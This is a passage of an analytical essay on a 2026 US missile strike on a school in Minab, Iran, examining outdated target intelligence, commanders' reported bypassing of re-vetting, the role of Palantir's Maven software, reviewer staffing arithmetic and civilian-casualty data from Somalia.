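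Few analysts were working on the Iranian navy. The Defense Intelligence Agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles, and on China and North Korea, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprint of a March New York Times article. Intelligence officers were expected to check the agency's old data against newer material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery. Investigators did not yet fully understand how the outdated data had reached Central Command, according to another reprint, The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*.

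### "Needed to be re-vetted"

In July CNN reported, citing three sources, that senior commanders had received messages before the war warning that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and that the targets "needed to be re-vetted". The commanders added the targets to the strike list anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so out of "expediency", because they wanted targets ready for the start of the war, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

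The warnings may have come from the cut-off dates that American doctrine requires for target intelligence. If so, the rule worked until someone with enough rank overrode it. No published account confirms that the warnings came from there or identifies who made the decision. The sources are anonymous, and if they work for an intelligence agency that supplied old data, they would have a motive to emphasise the commanders' role.

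The commanders' decision is partly defensible, because a warning that applies to hundreds of targets does not identify the one that is a school, and waiting to re-vet them all could have given Iran time to move its missile launchers. But fixed targets such as a naval base cannot be moved, so planners could have struck the mobile targets first and held the fixed ones with old records for a day or two, long enough for an urgent vetting request.

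A rough calculation suggests that a basic check was feasible. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to compare a target with a recent satellite image, 25 analysts could check 1,000 targets in one ten-hour shift. Fifteen minutes should be enough to notice a playground, though not to uncover a hidden command post. The estimate assumes that recent images already existed and that the analysts were available, which is not certain. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades and that he could barely find people for it in 2017. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

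A random audit of the list would have taken even less work, though it would probably have missed the school. A sample of 59 from 1,000 targets has a 6 percent chance of including any given target. But the audit could have shown commanders how many of their records were out of date, and a few examples of buildings that had changed use might have been harder to dismiss than a general warning.

The reported warnings could also make a considerable legal difference, because an innocent mistake is not normally a war crime and they bear on whether commanders knew that their information was unreliable. On Human Rights Watch's reasoning about self-created time pressure, the United States and Israel could not plead lack of time, because they chose when to begin the war. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers University, called the decision to go ahead with such old intelligence "inexcusable". *Deadly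 US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the attack on the school was one of two American strikes that may have been war crimes.

### Vetting, civilian harm staff and the last look

It is still unclear whether Central Command asked the intelligence agencies to vet the target. The command reviewed its targets before the operation, but vetting by the agencies is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

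If Central Command did skip vetting, the case strongly supports requiring it for fixed targets with old records. If the agencies vetted the site and concurred, they may have read the same false database entry as Central Command. Requiring the agencies to vote would therefore be a weaker reform than requiring a recent image of the site.

No civilian harm official reviewed the site before the strike, according to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, and by then Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk to almost nobody. A specialist would have had a good chance of finding the school from public sources. The school had its own website, and Reuters found archived copies that placed it next to the Revolutionary Guard compound. But a team of ten could not have researched 1,000 sites by hand in a few days. It would have needed software to compare the target list with maps and school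 directories, or an instruction to start with sites in towns that had old records.

Nobody has reported whether the school was on a no-strike list. If the official database classed the building as military, staff may never have had a reason to add it to the list.

A last check of the site would have been difficult, since the weapon was a long-range Tomahawk cruise missile and no account mentions a drone watching the site. An observer that morning might have seen children arriving or playing in the yard. Striking at night would have made a larger difference than a last check and required no additional intelligence, because the school would have been empty even if nobody had discovered the mistake. The planners of the surprise attack may have had reasons to strike in daylight, but none of them has explained the choice.

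### Did the software contribute?

In March officials blamed human error, and Albergotti reached the same conclusion. The main evidence is that the false entry was in the target database regardless of which software used it. Officials told The New York Times that investigators were examining whether AI models or other data-processing tools had played a part. The newspaper also reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, which works with Maven, does not directly create targets. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both could be accurate if the model selected or ranked entries from existing lists. Neither account establishes that any software picked out the school.

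By September, officials involved in the inquiry had told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with poor intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which also summarised the American reports, said some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets, but it did not flag the school.

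Palantir denies fault. The company told Bloomberg that it is "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. It has an obvious interest in that answer, but the first part is plausible, since government agencies maintain the databases. It also makes the staff's reported expectation more worrying. If checking the age of the data was never Maven's job, someone should have told the people who relied on it. (Palantir added such checks after the strike.)

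The officials' two explanations are fairly compatible. On present evidence, people made the original mistake and software let them act on it quickly, while some of them believed the software was checking for mistakes. This differs from the automation bias in most laboratory experiments, where a person accepts a wrong recommendation. At Central Command, some staff seem to have treated the absence of an alert as a sign that the data was sound. A screen could reduce that danger by showing which checks the software has not performed, with notices such as "no image newer than seven years".

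The warnings that CNN reported complicate this account. If senior commanders already knew that the list rested on old intelligence, an alert from Maven would have repeated something they had chosen to ignore. A specific alert, such as one saying that the building had a playground, might still have helped, because it would have been much harder to set aside than a general warning that the targets were old.

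It is also unclear whether a slower, manual process would have spared the school. President Trump had made Iran's navy a priority, so a naval base could easily have been on a list of 100 targets as well as a list of 1,000. Staff would have had more time to check each target on a shorter list, but they would have noticed the change only if they used that time to find a newer image.

### The unpublished investigation

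Cohen reports that within a week of the strike, analysts had completed the first two stages of the standard damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. By 11 March, two officials had told The Intercept that the military's preliminary findings also indicated US responsibility. President Trump had publicly suggested that Iran was to blame.

In the third stage of an assessment, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. As of early July, nobody had ordered this stage for the Minab strike. Three sources told Cohen that this was unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official replied that the separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage, because agencies with a role in the strike should not examine it. That is a fair reason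 for an outside investigation, particularly as the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied the old data, but it does not explain why the third stage could not also go ahead and provide evidence for the investigation.

Central Command was still launching strikes on Iran when, according to Cohen's sources, it restricted what investigators learned from their interviews to a handful of officers. If other targets had similarly outdated entries, the people approving them needed to know at once. A command can share a warning such as "check every site that used to be part of a larger base" without revealing who was at fault.

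The general submitted a first version of the report in April, and Central Command held on to it. The official who spoke to Cohen said it was delayed because the failures, which went back years and involved several layers, needed further examination. In June senators from both parties added a provision to the annual defence bill that would limit Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to 25 percent of his travel funds until he handed over this and other investigations, WOKV reported. Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That month Trump told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

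In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November midterms at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). After the 2021 Kabul strike, by contrast, the military admitted its mistake in less than three weeks. Democrats won control of Congress in the midterms and have promised to investigate Hegseth, as CNA's *Hegseth vows to keep fighting from Pentagon, defends Iran war* (2026) reports. Congressional committees can demand documents, so the report may reach lawmakers in 2027 even if the Pentagon never publishes it.

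### Which safeguards could have caught the mistake

The last column of the table is a judgement. It relies heavily on the reports that ordinary satellite images had shown signs of a school since at least 2018.

| Safeguard | Did it exist? | Did anyone use it? | Would it have caught the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corroboration with newer imagery | Yes, officers were expected to update old data | Apparently not | Very likely |
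| Re-vetting of old targets | Yes, in doctrine | Staff reportedly warned that it was due, and commanders bypassed it | Very likely, if it included a recent image |
| Vetting by intelligence agencies | Yes, but optional | Unknown | Probably, unless the agencies relied on the same database entry |
| Dissent channel | None known for individual staff; one analyst left a note in a separate tool | The note apparently never reached commanders | Yes, if the note had stopped the target until someone answered it |
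| Review by civilian harm staff | Yes, but much reduced | No | Probably, if they had time to examine this site |
| No-strike list | Yes | Unknown whether the school was on it | Yes, if staff had listed the school correctly |
| Red team for the target list | Optional | None reported | Probably, if it challenged entries with old data |
| Random audit of the list | None known | None reported | Unlikely to find this school, but likely to show that many records were old |
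| Minimum review time | None known | Not applicable | Only if the reviewer used the time to find newer evidence |
| Workload cap | None known | Not applicable | Possibly, by leaving more time for each target |
| Automatic check for outdated data | Some staff assumed that Maven did this | Maven raised no alert | Yes, if it used sources outside the old database and someone acted on the alert |
| Last check for civilians | In part | None reported | Possibly, if someone had watched the site that morning |

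## Whether careful review cancels the military gain

Commanders preparing the war on Iran reportedly put targets with old records on the strike list because they wanted the list ready for the first day. Re-vetting those targets would have taken time, and armed forces buy target-nominating software largely to save time. If a person has to spend half an hour examining each nomination, a commander may reasonably ask why the force has the software.

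*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, as saying that AI tools help leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had merged eight or nine systems into one, so staff could go from identifying a target to ordering an attack without switching programs. Officials also valued Maven's speed in producing a new target list after each round of strikes, because it gave Iran less time to recover.

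Speed can mean throughput, the number of targets a force can decide on in a day, or delay, the time each target takes from nomination to decision. A ferry company can carry thousands of people a day even if every crossing takes three hours, and adding ferries would let it carry more people without shortening the crossing.

### How many reviewers a careful check would need

The number of reviewers a force needs for a day's nominations is:

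reviewers = nominations × review time × reviews per nomination / shift length

Reviewing 1,000 nominations at 20 seconds each takes 5.6 person-hours, so one officer could finish them in a shift. At 30 minutes each, the review takes 500 person-hours, which would occupy 63 reviewers for an eight-hour shift. If two people examine every nomination separately, the force needs 125 reviewers.

| Time per review | Person-hours for 1,000 nominations | Reviewers, one per nomination | Reviewers, two per nomination |
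|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 11 | 21 |
| 15 minutes | 250 | 32 | 63 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 63 | 125 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 250 | 500 |

These are minimums, because people take breaks and nominations arrive unevenly. If reviewers spend 80 percent of each shift on files and work five days in seven, the number needed rises from 63 to about 110. By comparison, the main strike cells in the war against Islamic State had about 50 staff each. Shanahan's account of recruiting for targeting work suggests that finding suitable people may be harder than paying them.

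But a force seldom needs 1,000 decisions every day. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. At that rate, 22 reviewers could spend half an hour on each target, before allowing for breaks and days off. The count leaves out any nominations the reviewers rejected, which would take more time.

### What the software saves

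Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claims that executing 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks of planning, and that with AI one person can now do it in four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells the software, so his estimate of the labour saved is probably generous.

Even so, it weakens the case against careful review. Fifty people working ten eight-hour days put in 4,000 hours, or four hours per strike. The new method takes four hours in total, or about 14 seconds per strike. Adding a half-hour review of every target would bring the total to 504 hours, still 87 percent less than before. Using two reviewers per target would bring it to 1,004 hours, 75 percent less. The reviews would add a working day to a process that used to take two weeks.

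Some of the original 4,000 hours probably went on checking. An analyst who spent four hours on a target would have looked at images of it and might have noticed a playground. If the software removed that checking along with the clerical work, a review rule would restore some of it, and the force should not have counted the time it took as a saving.

### Targets that will not wait

Extra staff can shorten the queue before a review starts, but they can't cut a half-hour review to five minutes. Having a lawyer and an imagery analyst work on the same file at once would save a little time, but someone would still have to read what they both found.

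Some of the longest delays have little to do with how long anyone spends reviewing a file. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the retired lieutenant general David Deptula, who led air operations early in the war in Afghanistan, recalls planners telling him in 2015 that approving a target in Syria could take more than 45 days. Half an hour spent reviewing a file would be less than 0.05 percent of that time. Deptula blamed a rule that barred attacks on some targets unless forces were completely certain that no civilian would be harmed. Commanders could relax such a rule, or assign more surveillance aircraft to meet it, and still review every file carefully.

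A mobile launcher may leave during even a short review. If launchers stay exposed for ten minutes on average and are equally likely to leave at any moment, the share still there after *d* minutes is e^(−*d*/10). About 3 percent would leave during a 20-second review, 39 percent during a five-minute review and 95 percent during a half-hour review, however many reviewers the force employs. Almost all warehouses and naval bases would still be there after half an hour. A single minimum review time for all targets would therefore be too long for launchers or too short for buildings.

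A 2019 strike in Syria illustrates what can go wrong when there is no time for careful review. While American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, most surveillance was trained on it. Shabibi recounts that Maven's image recognition detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A passenger named Barakat, who said he and his friends were farm labourers on their way home, lost his right arm, and two of his friends died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

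The software correctly detected a vehicle, but that did not establish who was in it. With troops 300 metres away, the commander could not have waited half an hour to find out. Planners could have decided before the raid what evidence, beyond a vehicle's presence, would justify an attack. Published accounts do not show what rule applied. A short pause might also have helped, since pauses of 10 to 30 seconds reduced over-reliance on AI advice in some experiments.

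Urgent cases sometimes allow more time than they seem to. Houston Cantwell, a retired brigadier general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in 2010 he was flying an F-16 to protect a US Army convoy in Afghanistan when the convoy came under fire from buildings in a town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but he and his wingman held back because civilians were nearby and the enemy fire was doing little damage. A gunship destroyed the firing positions 15 minutes later. If the enemy fire had been accurate, Americans could have died because of the wait.

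### War against a strong opponent

The case for speed is strongest in a war between major powers. An enemy with thousands of missiles can destroy airfields and ships within hours, and any of its launchers that survive can fire again. A force that takes longer to approve targets may lose the weapons it needs to strike them. Defeat, or a much longer war, could also cause far more civilian deaths than careful review would prevent.

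Deptula makes a version of this argument about China. He expects thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, and thinks software for predicting civilian harm does not apply to attacks on an invasion fleet or on a general in a deep bunker. He also asks how many people died because American rules let the Taliban leader Mullah Omar escape in 2001. Nobody can answer that, but the question is fair, since counts of civilian harm leave out people who die because a strike was not carried out.

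At half an hour each, 10,000 nominations a day would require 625 reviewers, and 30,000 would require 1,875. No force is likely to assemble such a staff in the first week of a war. But many of the targets would be airfields, bridges and headquarters that planners already know about, and staff could review those in peacetime. Five reviewers could spend half an hour on each of 10,000 fixed targets in six months, if each worked 125 days. A few people could therefore review a force's whole list of fixed targets about every six months, provided that they had recent images and half an hour was enough for most sites.

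The remaining targets are those that appear during the fighting. Deptula's argument is sound for the bunker and the fleet, where civilians are scarce, and a commander could reasonably allow quick approval for warships in a defined area. But he also mentions cutting the lines of communication between Beijing and a regional command, and civilians use roads, railways and telephone networks too. A defence official told the magazine anonymously that using speed as an advantage creates "a much higher risk for civilians" and that Chinese jamming could send weapons astray. Reviewing the target list would not prevent jamming, but it could identify places where a stray weapon would do the most harm.

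Any exemption would need to depend on the kind of target and its surroundings. In Iraq and Syria, exemptions for urgent or defensive strikes grew until they covered much of the campaign, and almost every strike in a war with China could be called urgent.

### When weapons or information run short

Faster approval increases the number of useful strikes only if slow approval is limiting them. Suppose a force has 1,000 nominations, of which 900 are valid, but only 500 weapons, one per target. If it picks from the unreviewed list at random, it hits 450 valid targets and uses 50 weapons on wrong ones. The independent check from the earlier example leaves 855 valid targets and 20 wrong ones. From that list, the same 500 weapons hit about 489 valid targets, 39 more than without the check.

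With 1,000 weapons, the result reverses, because the check rejects 45 valid targets and the force hits 855 instead of 900. The break-even point in this example is 950 weapons, so review reduces the number of valid targets hit only if the force has weapons for more than 95 percent of its nominations. The benefit shrinks if the check and the software make the same mistakes. If they share half of their mistakes, the 500 weapons hit about 467 valid targets, and if they share all, the check has no benefit.

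One intelligence officer said the army stopped striking junior suspects at home in Gaza mainly to save bombs. If he was right, approving names in 20 seconds mainly helped the army use up its weapons sooner. But in Israel's earlier campaigns, the air force ran short of targets, so faster nomination and approval would have allowed more strikes.

Sometimes a force misses targets because its sensors cannot detect them, and an extra minute of approval time makes no difference to those targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captured less than half of the targets because the rest were camouflaged. His company and the other Ukrainian drone makers the newspaper interviewed always leave the final decision to an operator.

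A wrong strike can also leave the real threat in place. In Kabul, American forces followed an aid worker for a day and killed him with a missile, which could not have stopped anyone who was planning an attack. The loss of political support is harder to measure, but the 2015 strike on Hawija was still causing trouble for Dutch ministers in 2026. A government with that experience may hesitate to lend aircraft to the next coalition.

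### Letting software do the checking

Some people would solve the problem by giving more of the checking to machines. Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues for this in an essay for the Modern War Institute. He imagines soldiers who see a white van after receiving intelligence that links one to a threat. If they can judge the van by its movements and timing, he argues, a model can learn the same cues and apply them more consistently than a tired soldier. If the situation is too new for the model, he thinks a person under stress is unlikely to do better.

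Santoro adds that no procedure can eliminate both missed threats and mistaken attacks. Leaders should therefore decide beforehand how much of each they will accept and design the system to match, rather than leave the choice to whoever is on duty. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a drift in its pattern of engagements, and would not second-guess individual decisions under fire.

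His argument works best for fleeting targets, where the person and the software have the same information and there is no time to gather more. He says he is rejecting override by someone with "no more information than the system itself possesses". A reviewer of a fixed target can get more information by ordering a new image or telephoning an agency that has its own informants. Monitoring the system as a whole would also be a poor way to find one school among 1,000 targets, and estimating the system's error rate would still require people to check a sample of individual cases.

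Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control.

Palantir added automatic re-checking to Maven after the strike on the Minab school. According to a description quoted by Erfan, the new functions "re-review underlying intelligence" for anything that would disqualify a target and flag mistakes "that human review missed". On that wording, the software rereads the same evidence, so it could catch a contradiction but not a false record that the rest of the folder agrees with. Albergotti makes this point about the people who reviewed the Minab target, who would have had little reason to doubt the record unless they compared old images with current ones.

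Central Command has since added open-source material. If that material has a separate origin, it would lower *s* in the earlier formula, the share of wrong nominations that rest on shared data. Checking with a different language model would not lower *s* if both models read the same entry.

An older Palantir tool lets a force choose this independence. The Collateral Concern Check, demonstrated in 2025, searches within a set distance of a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and other civilian places. It always uses the no-strike list, and the customer can add other data, possibly including phone locations or recent photographs from aid groups. The customer also decides how far to search and how many times to run the check. A commander in a hurry could therefore search only the no-strike list, which Palantir acknowledges can be out of date, and the file would still show a completed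 check. A headquarters could prevent this by fixing the sources and the distance before the campaign.

Software is most useful here for choosing which nominations people examine. Suppose an automatic screen flags 60 of the 100 wrong nominations and 90 of the 900 right ones. Giving half an hour to each of these 150 takes ten reviewers. If they catch 80 percent of the mistakes they examine, they remove 48 and leave 52 on the list. Examining all 1,000 nominations would take 63 reviewers, who would remove 80 mistakes and leave 20. With the screen, each reviewer finds almost four times as many mistakes, but more than twice as many remain on the list. If the screen uses the same database as the nomination and flags only ten of the mistakes, 92 remain.

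### Published accuracy figures

These choices depend on how often the software is right, and the public data on its accuracy are old. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of an investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, includes the first Maven models' results, taken from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Air Force Times gives later results, including Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024.

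| Date | What the test measured | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First Maven models, fielded from 2017 | Detection in new terrain and uncertain conditions | Below 30%, at times below 10% |
| 2021 | An experimental Air Force targeting system in real conditions | About 25%, with 90% confidence |
| Published in 2024 | Maven identifying objects overall | About 60%, against 84% for human analysts |
| Published in 2024 | Maven in bad weather or poor visibility | Below 30% |

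The 2021 result is the most worrying for any plan to have people review only low-confidence nominations. An Air Force general called that system "confidently wrong" and blamed its training data. If the Air Force had used the system's confidence scores to choose which nominations people checked, reviewers would have missed most of the mistakes.

Image recognition has improved much since these tests, so Maven is probably more accurate today, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published newer results. Maven's models also change, and an error rate measured with one may not hold for another. Sankar said in October that the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic's models with those of other companies, and that people building applications could choose among them. Object recognition tests also don't show whether the software can tell that a building it correctly recognises has become a school.

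### Early Maven in Somalia

Supporters of AI targeting argue that it protects civilians as well as saving time. Airwars tested this claim in November 2026 using its records from Somalia. Manson reports that Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase there in December 2017. Shabibi compared alleged American strikes in the two years before Maven's arrival with those in the two years after it. The last row of the table shows deaths per strike.

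| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If strikes had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from the higher average number of deaths per strike.

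The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. If the published fractions correspond to about 9 of 64 strikes and 32 of 153, the share that harmed civilians rose by seven percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Chance alone could produce a difference of that size.

Other changes in 2017 could also explain the results. In March, President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. In Democracy Now!'s *The Hidden US Air War*, Brian Castner of Amnesty International says this change, which dropped an earlier standard of near certainty before a strike, made "a huge difference" to civilian casualties. The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that American forces could now attack anyone they considered a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, whether or not that person threatened the United States. Fewer strikes needed vetting by several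 agencies. Officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military used contractors more.

Some of these changes weakened the safeguards that careful review depends on, so lighter review could explain the Somali figures at least as well as software could. The comparison is also less clear because the rules changed about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" group mixes strikes under strict and loose rules. Amnesty counted 34 strikes in 2017 after the designation, more than half as many as Airwars recorded in its entire earlier period, although the two organisations may have counted differently.

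The underlying records also have gaps. *Appendix A* (2023), a data supplement hosted by the Promise Institute at UCLA, lists Airwars' sources as news reports, military statements, information requests, other researchers and Somali social media. US Africa Command had claimed 245 of the 329 likely American airstrikes in that dataset, and the other 84 may include strikes by other forces. The study gives a minimum of 104 deaths in four years, but *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived Airwars page, gives a minimum of 91 since 2007 for incidents with at least fair evidence. Airwars may have used a broader standard in the study or revised its records since.

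Official counts of civilian deaths are much lower. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) compared the two deaths Africa Command had acknowledged with Airwars' estimate of 71 to 139. The command had confirmed five by the time of the archived page. Al-Shabaab does have an interest in inventing civilian casualties, as the command argued in an earlier dispute, but that does not explain deaths that other sources support.

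In response to the November investigation, Palantir called its technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" but gave no figures. Bot Mutiny notes that the article includes no response from the Pentagon. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support this modest conclusion better than they support the headline, which suggests that the software is to blame.

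Somalia should have been a favourable place for Maven, whose developers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. But nobody outside the military knows which of the 153 strikes used it. In March, a spokesperson said the military itself had "no way of knowing" whether AI had played a part in specific strikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). The records that Schiff's and Kelly's bills would require could provide this information in future wars, if they showed which targets software had nominated.
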